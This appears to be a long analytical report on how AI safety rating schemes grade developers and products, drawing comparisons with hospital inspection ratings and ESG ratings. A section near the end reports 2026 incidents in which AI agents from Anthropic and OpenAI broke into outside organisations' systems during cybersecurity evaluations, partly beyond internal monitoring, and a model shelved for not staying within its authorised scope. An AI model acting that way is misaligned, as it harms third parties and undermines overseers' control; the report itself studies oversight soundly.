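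CQC no longer combines its ratings on the five questions into an overall rating for each NHS trust. It now gives each trust a single rating, for leadership, partly to avoid diluting its view of how well the organisation is run. Patients can still look up separate ratings for the trust's services. An AI scheme that grades a developer's governance separately from its products could likewise report the two grades without averaging them.

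### The Future of Life Institute's average

The Future of Life Institute uses no caps. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades with equal weight. Governance therefore makes up one sixth of a company's overall score.

Weighting all domains equally is still a choice. Information sharing has ten indicators and governance has four, so if reviewers treat the indicators within a domain alike, each governance indicator is worth about 4.2% of the total and each information sharing indicator about 1.7%. A designer can also double a subject's influence by splitting it into two domains.

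Anthropic's result shows how much depends on these decisions. FLI publishes domain results only as letters, so outsiders can recalculate the overall score only approximately. If every letter stands for the lowest score that earns it, Anthropic's six domains average 2.55, against a published 2.66. Starting from the published score and allowing for the range that each letter covers gives the following:

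| How to combine Anthropic's domains | Score | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all six, as published | 2.66 | C+ |
| Leave out existential safety | 2.85–2.93 | B- |
| Leave out governance | 2.53–2.59 | C+ |
| Keep all six, but score governance as zero | 2.11–2.16 | C |
| Take the worst domain | 1.3–1.7 | D+ |

Anthropic earned a B for governance. If the reviewers had given it no credit for governance, its overall grade would have dropped from a C+ to a C, and it would have finished second, still ahead of Google DeepMind. That would be a small penalty for a company that trains some of the world's most capable models.

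A worst-domain rule would not improve this index. Existential safety is the lowest or joint-lowest domain for all nine companies, so the rule would reproduce their grades in that domain. Six companies would fail, and readers could no longer distinguish Meta, which scored 1.32 overall, from Mistral, which scored 0.33. FLI could keep the average and add a cap, for instance by limiting any company that fails governance to a D. This cap would change no grades in this edition, because the companies that failed governance already score below a D overall, and Alibaba Cloud, with a D- in governance, would not be capped. But the leading companies would know in advance how neglecting governance would limit their overall grade.

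### Small changes near a boundary

Converting an average into a letter can also exaggerate small changes and hide larger ones. In the Future of Life Institute's editions of July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI's grades were C, C+ and C, which look like a rise followed by an equal fall. Its scores were 2.10, 2.31 and 2.28, so the rise was seven times as large as the fall. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much as OpenAI's between the last two editions, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C because the score didn't cross a grade boundary.

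Letter grades can also make different scores look equal. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as does FLI's summary table. Their scores differ by 0.27, nine times the drop that moved OpenAI from a C+ to a C.

If all seven reviewers had graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a B there instead of a C, its overall score would have risen by about 0.024, probably enough for a C+. Some domains have fewer reviewers, so each grade counts for more. Readers should therefore ignore a one-step change in the overall letter grade unless the score has also moved noticeably. A scheme could adopt a similar rule and change a published letter only when the score has crossed the boundary by some minimum, such as 0.1. This would occasionally delay a deserved change, but it would prevent headlines about a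 decline of 0.03.

### Why Common Sense Media doesn't average

Common Sense Media rates a product's risk on each of its eight principles but refuses to average the results, because strengths in some areas could then offset "failures in life-or-death ones". If a severe harm happens often enough, it determines the overall rating, however well the product does elsewhere.

Averaging grades can make a product look low-risk even when it has a risk that parents would not accept. Suppose a chatbot has minimal risk on seven principles and unacceptable risk on an eighth, keeping children safe, because it regularly gives advice on hiding self-harm. If minimal counts as 1 and unacceptable as 5, the average is (7 × 1 + 5) / 8 = 1.5, halfway between minimal and low.

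This is close to a worst-grade rule, but it applies to harms that testers have documented and depends on how often they occur. One bad answer that nobody can reproduce needn't give a product a low overall rating. The lack of numbers for likelihood matters even more here, because a company whose chatbot fails in one conversation in 500 could reasonably ask whether that is often enough to decide its rating. With millions of young users, even that rate would mean thousands of failures.

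Unlike Common Sense Media, FLI averages its grades, and it has a reasonable defence for doing so. Its domains mostly describe what companies do and disclose, and a poor record on information sharing doesn't by itself hurt anyone. The defence is weaker for the current harms domain, where xAI's F counts for no more than an F in information sharing would.

Refusing to average wouldn't have revealed the problem with the teenagers' chatbot, however, because any rule for combining grades can only use the grades that a scheme has collected. The chatbot's bad grade is for governance, and testers who pose as teenagers would find little harm to document.

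### One grade or a profile

Some critics would drop the overall grade and publish only the *profile*, the separate grades for each question. The chatbot's profile of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 1 contains all the information that the rules above use. A parent might accept the chatbot for now because it works well, while a school about to sign a three-year contract might refuse it because nobody can say who will approve the next version. The parent and the school care about different risks, and a rater can't settle that difference by choosing weights. Publishing only the profile also removes companies' incentive to argue over hundredths of a point near a grade boundary.

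Similar arguments have gone on in English care for years. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, reported during the 2025 consultation that many care home operators would prefer a narrative judgement to single-word ratings, which CQC had no plans to abandon. Operators have an interest in this change because it would spare them the label "inadequate". The Royal College of Nursing asked for ratings that show how different parts of a service are working as well as the whole. CQC also asked whether to bring back an overall quality rating for NHS trusts, but it found no clear consensus on what should replace its current model, so it is keeping the single leadership rating.

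The argument for an overall rating is that most people have one decision to make and want one answer. A parent choosing between two chatbots will not study ten grades and decide how to weigh them. If a rater publishes only a profile, journalists and shopping sites will combine the grades themselves, almost certainly by averaging, and will produce an overall "good" that a careful rater would have refused to give. A single grade is also easier for a regulator or school to refer to when setting a minimum standard.

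That reply is convincing for products, where somebody has to say yes or no, but much less so for developers. Hardly anyone makes a single decision about a whole company, and investors, officials and customers look for different things. A scheme could reasonably give each service an overall grade with caps, and publish only a profile for the developer. It should print the reason for any cap on the same line as the overall grade. The chatbot's rating would then read "requires improvement: nobody has clear authority to suspend the service".

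## Comparing services, developers and rating schemes

A school might compare the ratings of a tutoring chatbot and a companion app, and a journalist might compare this year's grade with last year's. Equal grades show equal safety only if the raters asked the same questions, tested in the same way and assessed services that people use under similar conditions. AI ratings rarely meet all three requirements.

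### How deployments differ

Suppose two chatbots each miss 1% of clear disclosures of self-harm, and a rater gives both the same grade. One teaches Spanish to adults, who clearly disclose self-harm in one of every 100,000 conversations. The other is a companion for teenagers, who do so in one of every 500. Over ten million conversations each, the language tutor would miss one disclosure and the companion would miss 200.

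The model's capabilities matter too. If a weak model agrees to write a cyberattack, the attack probably won't work. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks on them, for as little as $50 a run. A safeguard that fails once in 1,000 requests is far more worrying in a model like Mythos than in a weak one.

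FLI doesn't adjust its grades for capability. For example, it kept DeepSeek in its 2026 index although the company had no model in the top ten when FLI chose whom to rate. DeepSeek released a new model, V4, after that selection, and anyone can download DeepSeek's models and try to remove their safeguards. Both facts weaken the argument DeepSeek might make that it needs fewer precautions than Anthropic does.

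An agent's permissions matter for the same reason. A coding agent that wrongly tries to delete files once in 100 tasks is a nuisance if a programmer approves every command, but if nobody does, a company could lose its records.

Testers also have to decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. Leading developers look for dangerous abilities in "helpful-only" versions, which they haven't trained to refuse requests. This is good practice because it shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed. But a rater can't fairly compare those results with another company's tests of a finished product.

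Raters can easily overlook differences in how a chatbot performs across languages. A chatbot that recognises a suicidal message in English may miss the same message in Tagalog, or in slang that its developers have never seen. MLCommons uses a separate set of prompts for each language, and other raters should at least state which languages they tested.

### From failure rates to harm

Equal failure rates can also lead to very different amounts of harm. Suppose that a general chatbot has ten million conversations a day, and that a triage assistant sees 2,000 patients a day across several emergency departments. Both fail 0.1% of the time. Most of the chatbot's failures are rude or unsuitable answers, while the triage assistant's failures give a low priority to someone who needs a doctor at once. The chances of harm in this table are invented:

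| | Chatbot | Triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per day | 10 million | 2,000 |
| Failures per day at 0.1% | 10,000 | 2 |
| Chance that a failure causes serious harm | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Cases of serious harm per day | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Risk of serious harm per use | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5,000 |

The triage assistant's two failures a day do four times as much serious harm as the chatbot's 10,000. This result depends heavily on the kind of failure the chatbot makes. If its failures were missed suicidal messages, and one in 1,000 led to serious harm, the chatbot would cause ten cases a day. The two services would do equal harm if a triage failure were 5,000 times as dangerous as a chatbot failure.

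A patient or parent needs to know the risk per use, while a regulator deciding what to investigate first also needs to know the total harm. Raters should probably base the grade on the risk per use, because grading on total harm would penalise a service for being popular. They can print the number of users beside the grade.

A year without incidents is also much weaker evidence of safety for a small service than for a large one. If a certain kind of harm happens once in a million uses, the chatbot will cause it ten times a day and the triage assistant about once every 500 days.

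### Risk adjustment in hospitals

Comparing hospitals raises a similar problem. A hospital that takes the sickest patients can have more deaths than one that takes healthier patients, even if its doctors are better. Statisticians deal with this through *risk adjustment*. They use national records to estimate how many of a hospital's patients would have died with average care, given their age, diagnosis and other illnesses, and compare that estimate with the actual number of deaths.

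In the invented example below, 1% of low-risk patients and 10% of high-risk patients die nationally.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 900 | 400 |
| High-risk patients | 100 | 600 |
| Expected deaths | 9 + 10 = 19 | 4 + 60 = 64 |
| Actual deaths | 22 | 55 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 1.16 | 0.86 |

Hospital B's death rate is two and a half times Hospital A's, yet B does better than expected and A does worse.

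AI services lack the data for this calculation. It requires records, in the same form for many services, of who used each service, what risks they faced and what happened to them afterwards. Providers keep most conversation logs private, often have to guess a user's age and seldom learn whether a user later harmed themselves. England can count deaths after patients leave hospital because it links hospital records to death registrations, but nobody routinely links chatbot conversations to either.

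AI raters have an advantage over hospital inspectors because they can choose the cases each service handles. If they send the same 500 test conversations to every companion chatbot, differences between the chatbots' users don't affect the results. If providers also disclosed how often each kind of conversation occurs, raters could weight the results to match each service's users.

Risk adjustment can hide a problem that all providers share. If every companion chatbot serves depressed teenagers badly, the expected number of failures will be high, and a chatbot as bad as the rest will get an average score of 1.0. The parents of a depressed teenager need to know how often the chatbot fails teenagers like theirs.

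### Different tests on one scale

Some comparisons convert the results of different tests to a single scale, such as 0 to 1. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of research on evaluating AI models, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) did this to score ten models on seven indicators, including capability, privacy and transparency, using results that companies and researchers had published. They warn that "normalization does not make the underlying protocols equivalent".

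One of the indicators measures resistance to a single attempt at getting around a model's safeguards, and another measures resistance to 100 attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.95 on the first and 0.37 on the second. If one developer published only the single-attempt result and a competitor published only the 100-attempt result, the first developer's model would look far safer even if the two models were identical.

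The ten models' capability scores ranged only from 0.86 to 0.92, while their scores for resisting 100 attempts ranged from 0.15 to 0.52. Because the tests differed and 13 of the 70 values are estimates, Ulurmak and Kurban do not conclude that the models have become almost equally capable but differ in safety.

The evidence may be weaker still, because a second table in the paper, on the sources of the values, labels 27 of the 70 as estimated. These include eight of the ten scores for resisting 100 attempts, including the highest, Llama 4's 0.52. Ulurmak and Kurban explain that the two sets of labels record different things, but readers still cannot be sure how many of the values are reliable.

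### Companies under different laws

The law affects both how a company behaves and how much it publishes. FLI's briefing on Chinese law for reviewers sorts the rules into five kinds. National laws and regulations have the most force. Breaking them can lead to fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service or remove it from app stores. Local regulations mostly offer incentives such as subsidies. Technical standards are voluntary, but regulators refer to them when judging whether a company has obeyed the binding rules. Draft rules and policy statements have no legal force, though companies often adapt to them early.

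FLI says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep voluntary promises, which are common in the United States, or to follow draft laws and government standards, which are common in China. It therefore describes the rules and lets reviewers decide how much weight to give them. Reviewers also see the relevant parts of the EU's code of practice and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois, again as background rather than as grading thresholds.

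Taking Chinese regulation into account is fairer than assuming that a Chinese company without a published policy has no precautions. But it leaves open whether a company deserves credit for doing what the law requires. FLI says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than "independent safety leadership".

Whether a company takes a precaution voluntarily or because the law requires it matters in a rating of companies' initiative. It matters much less to users, who are just as safe if a company tests its chatbot only because a regulator insists. The same question will arise more often for American developers as states turn voluntary practices into legal duties. A rater could give credit for any precaution that a company demonstrably takes and note which ones are compulsory.

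The legal setting also explains only part of the results. Z.ai scored 0.88 and DeepSeek 0.47, even though both must follow the same national rules.

### Four ratings of the same two companies

Comparing ratings across schemes raises more problems than comparing them within one, as the ratings of Google DeepMind and Meta show. Besides SaferAI and FLI, at least two other schemes have rated both companies. On the website AI Lab Watch, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman scored how well developers work to avert catastrophic risks. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, scored the safety policies that companies had published before DeepMind had a safety framework.

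| Scheme | What it scores | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI (2025 study) | Safety frameworks | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch (last updated September 2025) | Work to avert catastrophic risks | 20% | 5% |
| FLI (July 2026) | The company's conduct as a whole | C (2.01 out of 4.3) | D+ (1.32 out of 4.3) |
| Leverhulme Centre | Published safety policies | 75% | 48% |

SaferAI rates DeepMind and Meta about equally, while AI Lab Watch gives DeepMind four times Meta's score. The Leverhulme Centre gives both companies much higher percentages than the other two schemes do, even though DeepMind lost marks for not yet having published its policy on increasingly capable models. To interpret these percentages, readers need to know what would earn 100% under each scheme.

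Some of these figures are also out of date. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in FLI's index between the last two editions.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors face the same confusion with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six ESG ratings of the same 924 companies, using 2014 data. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. Credit raters all estimate the chance that a borrower won't repay, whereas each ESG rater has to decide what good performance means. ESG raters agreed least about governance, where the average correlation was 0.30.

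Berg and colleagues divide the disagreement into three parts. *Scope* disagreement arises because one rater covers a subject that the other doesn't. *Measurement* disagreement is about how well a company does on a subject both cover. *Weight* disagreement is about how much each subject should count.

Here are two invented ratings of one AI company, with each subject's weight in brackets:

| Subject | Rater A | Rater B |
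|---|---|---|
| Testing | 40 (50%) | 40 (30%) |
| Governance | 40 (30%) | 70 (50%) |
| Military use | 50 (20%) | Not covered |
| Disclosure | Not covered | 80 (20%) |
| **Overall score** | **42** | **63** |

The overall scores differ by 21 points, which break down as follows:

- **Scope:** Disclosure adds 80 × 0.2 = 16 points to B's score, and military use adds 50 × 0.2 = 10 to A's. The difference is 6 points.
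- **Measurement:** If both raters gave testing and governance the same weight, say 40% each, they would still disagree about governance. That accounts for (70 − 40) × 0.4 = 12 points.
- **Weight:** The remaining 3 points arise because B gives governance more weight than A does.

To do this for real ratings, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and averaged each rater's indicators within a category. They used regression to estimate the weights that would best reproduce each rater's overall scores. These weights explained 79% to 99% of the variation in those scores. Finally, they broke down the differences between each pair of raters as above and calculated how much each part contributed across all 924 companies.

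Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. These shares depend on the method. In an alternative calculation, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight still mattered little. The need to treat missing data as poor performance may also have affected the results.

Raters disagreed even about facts that anyone can look up. Their assessments of whether a company's chief executive and chair are different people had an average correlation of 0.59. Part of the reason may be what Berg and colleagues call a *rater effect*, or halo effect, in which a rater that scores a company highly in one category tends to score it highly in others too. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores.

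Austin and colleagues (2015) found even less overlap among four national ratings of American hospitals in *National Hospital Ratings Systems Share Few Common Scores and May Generate Confusion Instead of Clarity*. Of the 844 hospitals that at least one scheme named as a high performer, only 10% were named by more than one, and none by all four. The schemes measured different things. *U.S. News & World Report*, for instance, concentrated on care for the most difficult cases, while others focused on preventable harm, and a hospital may be excellent at treating rare cancers and still have too many infections.

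### Why the AI ratings disagree

The same three parts help explain the disagreement about Meta and DeepMind. DeepMind has a higher grade than Meta in all six domains of FLI's index, so no choice of weights would put Meta ahead.

Differences in what the schemes cover explain much more. In its safety-frameworks domain, which uses SaferAI's indicators, FLI gives DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, only one step apart. The two companies are four steps apart on current harms, which SaferAI's study doesn't cover. AI Lab Watch likewise tracks companies' safety research, where DeepMind has a much stronger record than most of its competitors.

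The rest of the difference may come from measurement. Using the same indicators, SaferAI's scorers put Meta one point ahead of DeepMind, while FLI's reviewers put DeepMind one step ahead. But both companies updated their frameworks before FLI's latest edition, so changes in the frameworks may also explain part of the disagreement.

Schemes can also differ in how strictly they grade but still rank the same developers highest. SaferAI gave Anthropic's framework 34%, which would be an F in most American schools, while FLI's reviewers gave it a B-. Both schemes ranked Anthropic's framework first and OpenAI's second.

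Nobody can yet calculate the three shares for AI ratings as Berg and colleagues did for ESG ratings. They could estimate each rater's weights because they had data on 924 companies. FLI rates only nine companies on 37 indicators, so many different sets of weights would fit its results equally well. Scope probably contributes more to disagreement among AI ratings than among ESG ratings, since ESG raters at least claim to measure the same thing.

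There may also be a halo effect. Anthropic leads five of FLI's six domains, which may be because it is better run or because reviewers who admire its research also read its policies generously. FLI could use the individual grades it already holds to check whether reviewers who grade a company more generously than their colleagues in one domain also do so in others. A scheme can reduce the risk by having each rater grade one question for every company, rather than every question for one company.

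### Comparing one edition with the next

A company's grade can change because the indicators have changed. The two that FLI added in 2026, on major incidents and on military use, belong to the current harms domain, which now has nine indicators. If reviewers weigh the nine equally, the new ones make up 2/9 of that domain and 1/27 of the overall score. Even a company with an A+ on every older indicator and an F on both new ones would lose only about 0.16 points overall.

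That is still more than five times the 0.03 points that OpenAI lost between the last two editions, so the new indicators alone could account for its fall. They are unlikely to account for xAI's fall from a D to an F, because a D begins at 1.0 and xAI scored 0.65, a loss of at least 0.35 points. But xAI was only 0.05 points short of a D-, so the new indicators could have made the difference between a D- and an F.

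The calculation is only a guide, because reviewers can give an indicator as much weight as they like. They can also apply a new indicator unevenly. According to FLI, reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, whose work for the Pentagon and reported link to a deadly strike on a school drew criticism. But OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta had dropped earlier bans on military use. xAI had committed to military work "without ideological constraints", whereas Anthropic had kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Readers can't tell whether reviewers considered these facts without mentioning them.

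Grades are also hard to compare when they are based on evidence from different dates. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its December 2025 edition on 8 November, so the edition leaves out several models released soon afterwards, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The December grades reflect evidence from early November, while the July grades reflect evidence from early June, when several companies had different flagship models.

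A scheme that adds indicators could ask its reviewers to grade the affected domain twice, with and without the new indicators. Readers could then see how much of the change in the grade came from the additions. FLI can't work this out afterwards, because its reviewers grade whole domains rather than individual indicators.

### Fairer comparisons

Comparing services only within a class is probably the safest approach, because services in the same class have similar users, tools and likely harms. Possible classes include companion chatbots for teenagers and agents that can run code on live systems.

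METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and reports that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks specific to particular fields of use. SaferAI scored both companies on the same catastrophic-risk criteria it used for Anthropic, and Cohere came last with 8%. Cohere's low score may partly reflect the purpose of its framework.

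A drawback of product classes is that some will contain only two or three products. Classes also don't help a school choose between a specialised tutor and a general chatbot.

A common core of questions, with a separate module for each type of service, allows some comparison between types. A rater could compare the companion chatbot with the triage assistant on governance and on how providers handle complaints, but not on harm to users. The ESG study suggests that shared questions won't be enough, because measurement caused so much of the disagreement. Raters also need to answer the shared questions using the same kind of evidence, such as the records of the last three serious complaints.

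Raters can also publish the uncertainty in their results. Suppose one chatbot fails in 4 of 200 test conversations and another in 8 of 200. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.5% to 5% for the first and from 1.7% to 7.7% for the second, and a difference this large could easily arise by chance. With 2,000 conversations each and the same failure rates, the difference would be clear. Confidence intervals cover only this kind of chance variation, not errors caused by testing in the wrong language or leaving out the most vulnerable users.

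When differences are small, bands are less misleading than ranks. NHS England publishes a risk-adjusted death figure for each hospital trust and sorts trusts into three bands: higher than expected, as expected and lower than expected. It advises against ranking trusts by the figure. FLI's index, by contrast, ranks Z.ai fifth and Alibaba Cloud sixth with scores of 0.88 and 0.87, although Alibaba's letter grade is as good as Z.ai's or better in every domain. That ranking is a poor basis for choosing between the two companies. Nearly equal scores can still fall into different bands, so a rater should publish the underlying scores too.

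A more drastic remedy would be to make every scheme use the same method. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this for ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure, let companies learn to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. Their objection seems even stronger for AI, where most of the questions are only a few years old.

Standardising what companies disclose is more promising, and Berg and colleagues see benefits in doing so for ESG. Every provider of a companion chatbot could report the number of users under 18, the languages in which it has tested the chatbot and the number of serious complaints, using the same definitions. Raters could then base their grades on the same facts, though the grades might still differ.

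## When good product results hide weak governance

A service can test well because the people behind it are careful, or because nothing has gone wrong yet. The companion chatbot for teenagers in the earlier examples tested well despite a poor governance grade. A parent could fairly ask why governance matters if the chatbot works.

The argument for looking at governance has five steps:

1. The worst failures are rare, so most careless companies get through most years without one.
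2. A year without a serious incident is therefore weak evidence that a company is careful.
3. The company will soon replace the model that raters tested with a more capable one, which may fail in new ways.
4. Whether those failures reach users depends on who looks for them before release, who sees the results and who can delay the launch.
5. A rater who wants to know about next year's service therefore has to look at how the company makes decisions.

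The first two steps are mostly arithmetic. The fourth step is the easiest to dispute, because a company with impressive committees can still make terrible decisions.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a tester runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

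(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After *n* tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. The last column below applies the rule to the companion app in the earlier comparison, where teenagers clearly disclosed self-harm in 20,000 of 10 million conversations.

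| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Missed disclosures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.2 |

Even after 3,000 clean tests, far more than a person could run by hand, there could still be 20 missed disclosures. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't show that. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

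The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and don't overlap. If a tester writes ten prompts and rewords each one 300 times, the result provides much less evidence than 3,000 separate tests. The rule applies only to the version tested, so when the provider switches to a new model, the count goes back to zero until somebody repeats the tests. The company behind the teenagers' chatbot doesn't repeat them.

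Company records contain far fewer trials. If a developer has released ten models without a serious incident, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26% on the rate of serious incidents per release. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30%, because it is accurate only for larger n.) This record is therefore compatible with a serious incident after one release in four.

### How much a clean year proves

A rater can also ask how much a clean record should change their opinion of a developer. In a hypothetical group of 200 developers, 100 are well governed and each have a 5% chance of a serious incident in any year, while the other 100 are weakly governed and each have a 20% chance. Before seeing any records, a rater who picks one of the 200 at random has a 50% chance of picking a weakly governed developer.

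After one year, about 95 of the well-governed developers and 80 of the weakly governed ones have clean records. The weakly governed ones make up 46% of those 175 developers, so a clean year lowers the probability that a developer is weakly governed by only four percentage points, from 50%.

| Record | Well-governed developers with this record | Weakly governed developers with this record | Chance that such a developer is weakly governed |
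|---|---|---|---|
| One clean year | 95 | 80 | 46% |
| Three clean years | 86 | 51 | 37% |
| Ten clean years | 60 | 11 | 15% |
| An incident within one year | 5 | 20 | 80% |

It would take 13 clean years to bring the probability below 10%. ChatGPT has been public only since November 2022.

An incident is much stronger evidence than a clean year. It raises the probability of weak governance from 50% to 80%, and the developer would then need about eight clean years to bring it back to 50%. One in five developers with an incident is still well governed, so a rater should investigate before drawing a conclusion.

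These rates are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on them. If weakly governed developers had an incident in 40% of years and well-governed ones in only 1%, a single clean year would still leave a 38% chance of weak governance. Secrecy weakens the evidence further. If weakly governed developers in the original example hid half their incidents, a clean public record would lower the probability of weak governance only from 50% to 49%.

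### Where product and governance grades differ

The Summer 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is useful for finding companies that score well on current harms but poorly on governance.

| Company | Current harms | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- |
| Meta | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | D- |
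| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

For six of the nine companies, the grades for current harms and governance are the same or one step apart. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has the largest gap. Its current harms grade is one step below OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, but its governance grade is an F. Somebody who saw only the current harms grades would think the three companies were fairly similar.

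Z.ai received its F partly because it disclosed little about its governance, however. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure. Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing section of FLI's survey and has no public whistleblowing policy, so it scored 0.0 out of 10 for policy quality. Elsewhere in the survey, it reported that it has a safety centre with more than ten full-time technical staff, keeps records of all internal use of its models for at least 30 days, and checks those records for abnormal activity. FLI can't verify these claims, but they are a reason to read the F as a lack of evidence of accountability rather than as proof that nobody at Z.ai is in charge of safety.

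FLI assesses who can stop a release mainly under safety frameworks, a separate domain from governance. Readers who want to know whether anyone at a company can halt a launch will need the written findings in that domain as well as the governance grade. At xAI, for example, FLI found no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to a decision about deployment.

A written policy can also make a company look better than its conduct, as Meta's case shows. Its whistleblowing policy scored 4.7 out of 10, not far behind Anthropic's 5.7, and earned full marks for listing forbidden kinds of retaliation. But Meta also obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company. She faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

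Meta's score on one of the 29 items was already a warning, but averaging the items hid it. That item, the one that best matched Meta's conduct, was whether a policy says that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent someone from raising safety concerns. Anthropic and Google scored 9 on it, OpenAI scored 7 and Meta scored 0.

The policies also cover how to make a report much better than they cover what happens afterwards. All nine companies scored zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work, for having an outside body certify those systems, and for monitoring for retaliation in the year after an investigation. Only OpenAI received full marks for updating the person who made the report on progress within three months.

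SaferAI's study of safety frameworks found a similar pattern. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. But seven scored 10% or less for having anyone whose job is to challenge management's decisions. Stelling and colleagues also found no company that clearly had a central team coordinating all its work on AI risk. These gaps add to the missing risk officers and internal auditors described earlier.

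Some companies have one of the necessary parts of governance. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, each scored 90% for oversight by a board committee, and OpenAI's board can reverse management's decisions. Anthropic scored 75% for outside audits, but the policy SaferAI assessed limited those audits to checking whether the company followed its procedures, so an auditor could confirm that the right people had signed a decision without judging whether it was a good one.

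Governance is also where companies could improve most by copying each other. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every governance criterion would score 75%, while the median score is 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest the problem is mainly that companies haven't adopted established practices, such as the risk committees and internal audit that banks, airlines and nuclear operators have used for decades. By contrast, methods for measuring the risks of new AI models may not exist yet.

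### The agent incidents of 2026

Within weeks of the index's publication, the two companies at the top disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, which provided a rough test of these grades. The July dates for OpenAI below come from its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

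| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of the tests in which Anthropic's models breached outside organisations |
| 3 June | FLI stops collecting evidence |
| 11–13 July | An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses breaches of three organisations |

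FLI's reviewers graded Anthropic in June without knowing about tests that dated back to April. The company's public record looked cleaner than its actual record. These dates don't show when anyone at Anthropic first noticed the problem, which a rater would most want to know. A company that discovers and discloses a breach in July has a monitoring problem, but if it knew in April, it also has a reporting problem.

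The victim disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. FLI's evidence included a description of how OpenAI uses another AI model to review the actions of its standard internal coding agents and alert the company. The agents involved in July were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, which that monitoring may not have covered. A reviewer could not have told from the description what the monitoring did not cover.

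The companies' responses are evidence too, because they show that somebody could stop work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had dropped a planned release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Dropping the release is the best evidence of working governance, since OpenAI did it before the public could use the model. A rater would still need to know who ordered each pause and whether anyone had asked for one earlier.

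Anthropic and OpenAI run some of the most capable agents, so they have more opportunities for this kind of incident, and both published what they found. A company that never checks its agents would have nothing to disclose. These incidents therefore don't show that FLI's ranking was reversed. Incidents at two companies also can't show whether governance grades predict harm, but they do show that a grade can fail to reflect events that have already happened.

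### What CQC learned from "well-led"

CQC grades leadership under the last of its five questions, whether a service is well-led. The eight statements under this question in the 2023 framework covered the following:

- shared direction and culture
- capable and compassionate leaders
- freedom to speak up
- equality among staff
- governance and management
- partnerships
- learning and improvement
- environmental sustainability

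A rater of AI companies would probably drop some of these, such as environmental sustainability, which has little to do with whether anyone can stop a dangerous release.

CQC's ratings should make it possible to study whether a poor grade for leadership gives early warning of worse care. A researcher could select care homes that were "good" on the other four questions, group them by leadership grade, and compare their results at the next inspection. Ideally, the later inspectors wouldn't know the earlier grades, since an inspector who expects a decline may be more likely to find one.

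Little of the published research tests whether weak leadership comes before a decline. *Intelligent Monitoring?* tested whether the statistics that CQC used to choose which hospitals to inspect could predict the ratings that inspectors then gave. It used 103 inspections of 90 NHS hospital trusts between 2013 and 2015, and concluded that they could not. Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, studied the same problem by building models on some trusts and applying them to the rest. Both studies tried to predict ratings from performance figures, so neither can show whether weak leadership comes first.

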